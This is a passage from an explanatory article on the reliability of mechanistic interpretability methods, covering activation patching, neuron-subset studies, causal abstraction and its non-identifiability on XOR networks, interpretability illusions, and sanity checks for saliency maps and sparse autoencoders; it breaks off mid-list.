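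Zhang and Nanda showed that where a fact appears to be located can depend on the method. They traced facts in GPT-2 XL twice, once by adding noise to the subject and once by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects, and across different settings it was two to five times higher with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, though, swapping gave the sharper peak, so they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates. In the "Mary" task, noise made an early attention head that normally helps look harmful, apparently because the noise disrupted what the head attends to.

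The choice of measure also matters. Suppose that only two words are possible and that the right one is 4 points behind in the corrupted run, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. Restoring a head that puts it another 2 points behind lowers the probability to 0.2%. This change is almost invisible on a chart of probabilities, although the head's effect on the scores is large. Using swapped names, Zhang and Nanda detected one of the two heads that oppose the correct name when they measured probability. They detected both when they measured the difference in scores. They recommend swapping words and measuring score differences.

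### Twelve neurons and all their subsets

Many demonstrations remove or replace a whole group of neurons. In one, from the Goodfire essay, removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Prompted by this demonstration, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

In the first study, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, choosing between two cities each time. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage or seemed likely to do the most. Zeroing them cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had practically no effect. The separate effects of the 12 neurons added up to almost exactly their combined effect, and zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.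 By the usual standards, Yavuz had found a group of neurons for recalling capitals.

Then Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% at most. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically within 0.12 of their average when their usual size was about 2.5, so they could hardly have carried any information specific to Paris. Later layers apparently depend on a constant contribution from these neurons, much like the fixed offset that worried Wang and colleagues, and zeroing removes it. Comparing a group with random neurons shows that the group matters more than most, but not that it carries information about the question.

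The second study used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King. The answer is Scar, but the model has to identify Simba first. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and tested three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, on the 10 or 11 that each could answer with enough confidence. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

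A group of 12 neurons has 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, so Yavuz could test every one of them. The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. Often two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

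| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Of these, with two separate subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

These subsets need not be backups for one another, because simple addition can produce the same result. For example, if 12 neurons each move the margin by 0.6 points and the right answer leads by 3, any six of them can overturn it, so the group splits into two halves that each succeed. If the lead is 5 points, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. The data are roughly consistent with this explanation. A sum of single effects, scaled down somewhat, fitted most of the results, and separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4 points but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so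 this pattern needs confirmation.

The groups in the second study were also more specific than those in the first. Their effect carried over to rephrasings of the same question, but on other questions it was typically only 9–18% of the margin. However, copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically lowered the margin by 85–92%, so much of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" and does not require information about Simba.

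These are small studies of small models, and all the claims about subsets concern 12 neurons that Yavuz had already selected for their individual effects. That selection could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token, compared each group with a single random one, and did not check the separate subsets by having the model write out its answer. The studies did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. Still, they suggest an easy remedy, which is for researchers to report what happens when they use values from other inputs, how many neurons are enough, and how large the model's initial lead was.

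### States that no text produces

Patching values from one real run into another can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose that a layer's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing individual numbers will eventually produce an unnatural state for almost any shape the natural states fill. It also finds that three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's version, move real models' activations away from their natural values.

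An unnatural state often does no harm, because the difference does not affect what later layers compute. The danger is that such a state activates a normally inactive part of the network that happens to produce the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues built a small example network that takes four numbers and outputs "A" if any of its three units is active. Inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first two units detect class A. The third adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and sets negative results to zero, so it is inactive for all four inputs.

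A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A", as the researcher predicted. But the two units that normally detect A are inactive, and the output comes entirely from the third unit, which now has an activation of 0.5.

One precaution is to discard interventions that move activations too far from their natural values. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations beyond a set distance and marks them as harmful if they also have a sizeable effect on the output. Grant and colleagues proposed a training penalty to keep altered activations close to natural ones. In one experiment on a language model, it did this without making the interventions less accurate. They acknowledge that the penalty reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate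 it, and that they have no general way to recognise the harmful cases.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such precautions by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance. Given one success that relied on a hidden pathway and one that did not, they gave the first a more unnatural score only 21–46% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A likely reason is that a hidden pathway lets a small change alter the model's decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger one.

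Liu and Chen had more success looking later in the network. Their test holds each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test picked the right one of two successes 82–100% of the time when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. On the three larger models, it was right 39–70% of the time when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. A refined version usually did better, but not in every model.

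They then applied the range test to ordinary models with nothing added. At most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that one form of the problem is rare, but the test had detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron in range, so nobody knows how common such pathways are in ordinary models. The risk also grows when a computer searches for the intervention that works best. When the more visible pathways had been planted, 81–100% of such a search's successes on the "he" and "she" task depended on them. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share to under 5%.

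### What a well-controlled intervention establishes

The "Simba" experiment supports the claim that, in Llama-3.2-1B, copying 12 particular activations from the question about the main character into the two-step question makes "Simba" a more likely answer than "Scar". Yavuz changed the activations directly, so a common cause can't explain the link, as it could for a link found with a probe. Random neurons didn't produce the same result, so the choice of neurons matters. The chosen group had only a weak effect on other questions, so its effect is mostly specific to this one.

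Stronger claims require further tests. To show that the model needs a part, researchers have to remove it along with anything that could replace it. To show that the part's influence on the output is direct, they have to hold later components at their original values. To show that the part carries the main character's identity, they have to copy in its values for other characters and get the matching names, as Zahedi and colleagues did with countries and their capitals.

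## Can several incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Researchers can test whether a part of a network matters by replacing its value with one from another run. To test what the part computes, they check for causal abstraction, in which a simple algorithm and the network respond the same way to matching changes in their internal variables. This is one of the strictest tests in use, but passing it would show how the network works only if no other algorithm, and no other place in the network, could also pass.

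### Swapping a value inside XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", is a task small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it, which can go by the name "or-but-not-both", is

(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

Its inner variables are *a* OR *b* and *a* AND *b*. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain neuron holds the value of *a* AND *b*. She can check this with an interchange intervention, which moves a value from a source input to a base input:

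1. On the source input (1, 1), the algorithm's value for *a* AND *b* is 1.
2. On the base input (1, 0), *a* OR *b* is 1 and *a* AND *b* is 0, so the output is 1.
3. She runs the algorithm on (1, 0) again but sets *a* AND *b* to 1, its value from the source. The last step is now 1 AND NOT 1, so the predicted output is 0.
4. She runs the network on (1, 0) with the neuron's activation copied from a run on (1, 1), and looks at whether the output drops from 1 to 0.

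Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network does what the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>*b*,*s*</sub> [*A*(*b*, *s*) = *N*(*b*, *s*)]

In this formula, *n* is the number of possible inputs, and *b* and *s* now stand for the base and the source. *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's output after the swap, and *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs. For a language model, researchers can only try a sample of the pairs.

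Another algorithm, "exactly-one", computes XOR without using either of those inner variables:

(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

The two algorithms give the same answer to every ordinary input, so only a swap can tell them apart, and not every swap does:

| Base | Source | Output of or-but-not-both after swapping *a* AND *b* | Output of exactly-one after swapping *a* AND NOT *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
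| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

These predictions agree on 10 of the 16 pairs. If the network ran exactly-one and the researcher had mistakenly picked the neuron for *a* AND NOT *b*, her hypothesis would score 63%. So the test can reject a wrong explanation, at least when the researcher has chosen in advance which neuron to swap.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead makes swaps that should not affect the network's performance if the hypothesis is right. If a neuron holds only *a* AND *b*, its activations on (1, 0) and (0, 0) should be interchangeable, because *a* AND *b* is 0 for both. Researchers make many such swaps at once, throughout the network, and measure how much of its performance survives. Performance falls when the hypothesis leaves out something important. But a vague hypothesis is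 easier to pass because it permits few swaps, and a hypothesis that permits none will always pass.

### Searching for the right direction

Because a variable may lie along a direction across many neurons, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, or DAS, which looks for the direction automatically. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the swap is

*h*′ = *h*<sub>base</sub> + (*w* · (*h*<sub>source</sub> − *h*<sub>base</sub>)) *w*

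This gives the base run the source's value along *w* and leaves everything at right angles to *w* alone. DAS starts with an arbitrary direction, makes the swap for many pairs of inputs, and compares the network's output with the output *y* that the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write the quantity to minimise as

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y* | base input, swap)

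where *p* is the probability that the network gives to *y* after the swap. Training adjusts *w* to lower *L* but never touches the network's own weights. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs held back from training. For a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole list of activations and swaps the first few numbers of the rotated list.

DAS finds variables that nobody could find by testing neurons one at a time. But it trains a direction to produce the same result that later counts as evidence, so it has many chances to find one that works for the wrong reason.

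### One tiny network, 45,702 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of this kind single out one explanation, a property statisticians call identifiability. They trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one.

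Méloux and colleagues began with circuits because many researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. They tested every subset of the network's neurons and connections by deleting everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that always matched its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

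Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, as DAS does. To imitate them, Méloux and colleagues took only two algorithms for XOR and tried assigning their inner variables to different groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm, after leaving out any that a broader assignment included. By the field's own standards, this network of six hidden neurons had 45,702 perfect explanations in all. Most of them contradict one another because they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

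### Where the extra readings come from

A similar network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail helps explain the total. It had 59 perfect circuits, and one of the smallest had 24 readings. In that circuit, the activation of one neuron in the first hidden layer is highest when neither input is on, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. To read the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to divide these three levels into two groups. Dividing them between the lowest and middle levels gives "not both", while dividing them between the middle and highest gives "neither", and both readings fit the activations perfectly.

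A better description might be that the neuron counts the inputs, but the search allowed only on-or-off variables. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from describing a neuron with three levels as if it had two, and allowing variables with more than two values would remove that part.

Some of the ambiguity also comes from combinations that never happen. A second-layer neuron receives input from a "not both" neuron and a "neither" neuron. Whenever "neither" is on, "not both" is on too. The researcher could say that the second-layer neuron is on when "not both" is off, or that it is on when "not both" and "neither" are both off. These rules differ only if "not both" is off while "neither" is on, and no input produces that, so running the network on more inputs would never distinguish them.

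Some of the disagreement is also less serious than the counts suggest. The researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four passed. One was "*a* or *b*, but not both". Another, NOT ((*a* AND *b*) OR NOT (*a* OR *b*)), is the same formula with the on and off labels of its inner variables reversed, and it fitted the same neurons. The other two repeated a step that had no effect on the result. All four therefore amount to one idea about how the network computes XOR. Where it does so is still unclear, because either of two neurons in the first layer could serve as *a* OR *b*.

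### Bigger networks and harder jobs

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count on many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of readings of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The count of readings covers only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, because they did not search the others. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment.

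Training networks on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, trained to compute up to six logic gates at once, the number fell significantly up to four gates and then stopped changing measurably. A likely reason is that a network computing more gates has fewer spare neurons that could form alternative explanations. Language models perform a huge variety of tasks, which might reduce the number in the same way, but they are also vastly larger, which could increase it. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

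Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, and a few small layers at the end. They could search only the small layers, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any of these can continue a working circuit from the earlier layers, so if the earlier layers contain one, the whole network has at least 3,209. The problem of multiple circuits therefore persisted with real images and a larger network, although telling zeros from ones is a very easy image recognition task.

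*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks perform group operations, a family of tasks that includes the clock arithmetic described earlier. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared directly because their experiments differed.

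### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits repeatedly and compared them. The model's task was to copy from a pattern. After a sequence like "A B C D", some unrelated words and "A B C" again, it should produce "D". They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, in five sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

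The study varied only how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a mixture. For each of these five conditions, it used three sets of words and extracted a circuit from each model for each set, which produced 75 circuits. The extraction program, ACDC, cuts connections one at a time and leaves a connection out if cutting it hardly changes the model's output.

The circuits differed even within the same frequency band. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two circuits for different bands. This difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models. A researcher who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have concluded that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

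But these differences had almost no effect on what the circuits could do. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the connections common to all. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the band the connections came from. In every model above the smallest, connections selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuits. Copying activations from a run with rare words into a run with common ones, or the reverse, also made those models produce the source run's answer at least 94% of the time.

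They call this "phantom specialization". A failure to find real differences would prove little if the method could not detect them, so they trained small models on a task that requires two different routes. The model had to copy from the text after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two routes relied on different parts of the model. They then applied the original method to these models and found that connections from one route were useless for the other.

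Real language models can also have several perfect circuits, but the problem is milder than in the XOR networks. The Pythia circuits differ in which connections they include, but they mostly share a mechanism in which some attention heads record which word came before each word and others use this to find the earlier pattern and copy what followed. Several circuits together can therefore be a fairly good guide to exactly where the mechanism runs, although any one alone is a poor guide.

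Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for a task with one known mechanism. Unlike Méloux and colleagues, they did not test rival algorithms, so their study doesn't show that this mechanism is the only one that would pass. They also can't tell whether the models contain several independent pathways or whether ACDC chooses arbitrarily between interchangeable connections. A smaller experiment on matching "is" or "are" to a noun gave similar results, but both tasks are narrow. ACDC also made a single decision about each connection for all positions in the text, so it could have missed differences at particular positions.

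Two circuits may also have the same parts but work differently. In the task with "Mary" and "John", researchers found that the same name mover head can carry different internal signals for different wordings of the sentence.

### A map that fits anything

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher must specify how the network's activations correspond to the algorithm's variables. DAS allows only rotations, so every variable must lie along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however nonlinear, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

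Their proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs lead to the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on every input producing distinct activations, so a map can identify the input from them and look up the value of the algorithm's inner variable. After a swap, the map has to turn the result back into activations for the rest of the network. Activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts exist at every layer, so the map can always return some. The map therefore works as a giant lookup table, and nearly all of the agreement comes from it rather than from the network.

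Experiments showed that a computer can learn such maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues perfectly aligned Pythia models with an algorithm for the "Mary" task, even though the models had random weights and so had learned no English. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. They also aligned it with two small trained models that had never learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, their most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps scored well only as the model improved.

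The flexible maps did much worse when the training and test sentences had no names in common. IIA was low, so the map had apparently memorised the names instead of learning anything general. The researchers also could not fit every algorithm in practice. On a simpler task that compares pairs of items, IIA stayed around 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the items, even with a flexible map. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

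Defenders of causal abstraction can fairly reply that most researchers use linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, although small networks trained on special tasks do have such variables. The restriction to linear maps is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, but the test cannot check it. If a linear map fails, the algorithm may be absent, or the model may store its variables along a curve. Allowing non-linear maps in order to distinguish these cases would also allow maps that act as lookup tables.

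### Can a straight direction mislead?

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that even straight directions can give false results, because swapping values along a direction may change the output by switching on a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

A made-up network with three activations shows how. Let *x* be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the next layer computes

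output = 3 × (second activation) + (third activation)

A positive output means "true". Normally the output equals *x* and comes entirely from the third activation, because the next layer ignores the first activation and the second is always 0.

The direction *w* = (0.71, 0.71, 0) points equally along the first two activations. Suppose the base is a false statement, (−1, 0, −1), and the source is a true one, (1, 0, 1). By the formula for DAS, the swap adds (1, 1, 0) to the base and produces (0, 1, −1). The output is 3 × 1 − 1 = 2, or "true". Swapping from the false statement into the true one gives −2, or "false". This direction has a perfect IIA, although it combines one activation that has no effect on the output with one that never varies without a swap. The third activation, which normally determines the output, keeps its old value in both swaps.

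In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that good explanations also count as illusions under this definition. For example, an earlier layer might write the same value to two neurons while the next layer reads only one of them. A direction across both neurons naturally describes how the earlier layer stores the value, but a rule against directions with an ignored part would reject it. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had observed in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

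Both sides left room for agreement. Makelov and colleagues wrote that swapping along directions is not inherently unsuitable for interpretability, and they discussed what further evidence it needs. Wu and colleagues thought Makelov's examples had advanced the field, and Geiger became a co-author of the 2024 conference version of Makelov's paper. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is about goals, because a direction that predicts and controls the output is useful whether or not the network normally uses it.

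The reply is convincing against a blanket rule, but it doesn't apply to the direction in the made-up network. In the kind of case Wu and colleagues describe, the part that the next layer reads varies with the stored value, whereas in the made-up network it is always 0 until the researcher interferes. This suggests checking whether the part that affects the output ever changes in normal use.

### A carry that the model doesn't need

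That check can also fail. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe directions that combine two active but unrelated things. They gave Pythia-1B sentences like "The woman next to the counter" and looked for a feature through which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. But its activations differ between "man" and "woman", and moving them along another direction changes "is" to "are". A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation linked the two, so swapping in a feminine subject made a plural verb more likely.

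Nobody would believe that explanation, but the same thing happened with one that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such two-digit sums right, and a well-known benchmark suggests that it may use a carry variable. If it does, replacing that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

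A rotation could not reliably find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then plotted the model's answers as they moved its activations around the two dimensions the map had found. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but the answer shifted by 10 along a perpendicular one. In the same plot for a real feature, whether a noun is plural, each group of sentences already lay in the region where the model produced the matching verb. When the researchers removed the two carry dimensions, the model's accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before and about the same when they removed random dimensions.

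The small loss is good evidence that the model adds without this "carry", though the researchers acknowledge that a backup might have made up for it. This swap succeeded without finding a carry variable, but Llama may still have one. Pure rotations are safer, but the researchers also proved that they can create the same kind of false feature under stricter conditions.

### What would narrow the choice?

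Preferring the simplest explanation is the most obvious remedy, but only a partial one. It helps against padding, such as the XOR formulas that repeated a step, but the circuit with 24 readings was already one of the 12 sparsest in its network. Méloux and colleagues also ask why an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron. Trained networks don't always work in the simplest way, as the backup heads in GPT-2 show.

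More varied interventions are better at separating rival explanations. Swapping only from (1, 1) into (1, 0) would not separate the two XOR algorithms, but adding one swap from (0, 0) would. Researchers can choose swaps for which the rival algorithms give different outputs, but only if they have thought of those algorithms. They can also set inner variables to combinations that no input produces, such as "neither" without "not both". This carries risks because it puts the network in an unnatural state, but some ambiguity will remain if researchers avoid it.

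Explanations should also account for the parts they leave out. An algorithm can have perfect IIA, as researchers usually measure it, even if it covers only some of the neurons. Méloux and colleagues point out that stricter versions of causal abstraction require an explanation to include every part of the network or give a causal reason to ignore it. Removing the supposed carry was a test of this sort. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable, which requires a definition that gives each variable its own block of the network. However, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it awkward for explanations that are only partly right, as most explanations of language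 models are.

Limits on the maps are necessary because of the lookup tables, but the false carry shows that they are not sufficient. They work best with a test on new material. The maps that aligned random models with the "Mary" task failed on unfamiliar names, so a researcher who had held back some names for testing would have found the problem.

It would also help if researchers stopped presenting one explanation as the only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times, keeping the connections that appear in most of the extractions, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before calling it specialised. They also found that the common practice of keeping all the outgoing connections of every chosen part raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 22–85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly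 complete. For claims about causes, *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions under which their evidence would point to one explanation, test at least one of them, and say what would change if it were false. Statistical estimates of uncertainty could make such reports more precise.

The last option is to accept several explanations. This is reasonable if they differ only in labels or in which of two interchangeable connections they include, or if the aim is to predict and steer the network in situations like those already tested. It is much riskier if the explanations will be used in new situations. Someone who had tried only the swap from (1, 1) into (1, 0) could use either XOR algorithm to predict its result, but would need the right one to predict the result of a swap from (0, 0).

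## How are the inspection methods themselves tested?

When a method reports something plausible about an ordinary language model, researchers usually have no correct answer to compare it with. So they also test their methods on systems where they know the answer. Some contain nothing to find, so any finding is a false alarm. Others, like the 6502 microprocessor, contain a mechanism that somebody deliberately built, and researchers can check whether a method finds it.

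### The salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time identified places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to follow the task.

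The mistake came from the number of tests. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If it flags every voxel with a result so strong that chance alone would produce it only once in 1,000 tests, it will flag about 130 voxels in a brain with no activity. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, the threshold for each voxel must be 0.05/130,000, or about one in 2.6 million.

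Bennett and colleagues complained that investigators often ignored such corrections. When the team applied one to the salmon data, the active regions disappeared, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

Researchers used GPT-4 to try to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. If one neuron in 1,000 passes a test by chance, about 307 of them would seem to track any property a researcher chose, even if none did.

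### Heat maps from a scrambled network

Image-recognition networks had their own version of the salmon. A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the network's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a tiny model with two pixels and the score

*f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

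the gradient is just (*w*₁, *w*₂), so a model with different weights gets a different map. Other methods modify this calculation to get cleaner pictures, and for years researchers judged them mostly by how sensible the pictures looked.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the network recognises birds should change completely. Maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM did change. But a popular method called guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network was randomised.

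The maps from two more methods still showed the outline of the bird, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original maps. These methods multiply the gradient by the image or something close to it, which explains why the outline remained. Someone looking only at the pictures could easily have missed the change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in an image, as if the network had learned what digits look like. The researchers found that such maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a network or training data.

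Whether guided backpropagation passes a sanity check depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object in trained networks and produced different-looking maps for a random network. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that the method's original failure shows that for some combinations of network, method and task, the network's built-in structure is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. The failure doesn't prove that the method ignores weights in general. It is still a good reason to distrust the method on those tasks, and nobody would have noticed the problem from the maps alone.

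### Readable features without any learning

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, raise the same suspicion. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of different sizes and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe what activated each one. They checked the descriptions by showing a language model text with certain words marked and asking whether the feature was really active on those words.

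In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers, so the test was not so easy that any input would score well.

Some of the features show how a random model can do so well. One was active on the word "trainers", another on "papers" and a third on "small". Random layers scramble the numbers for a word in much the same way each time, so "trainers" remains recognisable. An autoencoder can find a feature for it and a language model can describe that feature accurately, but the description reveals nothing that the model learned.

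Heap and colleagues could tell the trained model from the random ones by counting how many different words activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. In the random models, those features mostly responded to only one or a few words. The researchers criticize average scores, which can be high whether or not a model has been trained, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

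Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the part that determines when each feature is active. A third version could adjust its directions but had to keep them fairly close to their random starting points. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

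The third version's directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to pick up a good deal of real structure, so its success doesn't mean that random directions are as good as learned ones. But if the usual scores barely separate it from an autoencoder whose directions can turn freely, a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best found 43%. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations quite well while missing most of the features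 that make them up.

### Sentiment in an untrained BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) brings such cases together and proposes a general remedy. It opens with a small demonstration in which the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT with random weights and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then looked for correlations between patterns in these averages and whether the review was positive. Some correlations had a *p*-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing would.

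The correlations repeat the error in the salmon study, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's success is more troublesome because it isn't a statistical fluke. A random network still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different lists of numbers, and a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which list goes with bad reviews. The probe is picking up real information, but that information was already in the input words.

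The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result would change with a different sample, random seed or setting. Forgetting to correct for multiple tests belongs here.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A straight direction for the car's position in Goodfire's hill-driving network would be an example.
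- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as they did for the XOR network.
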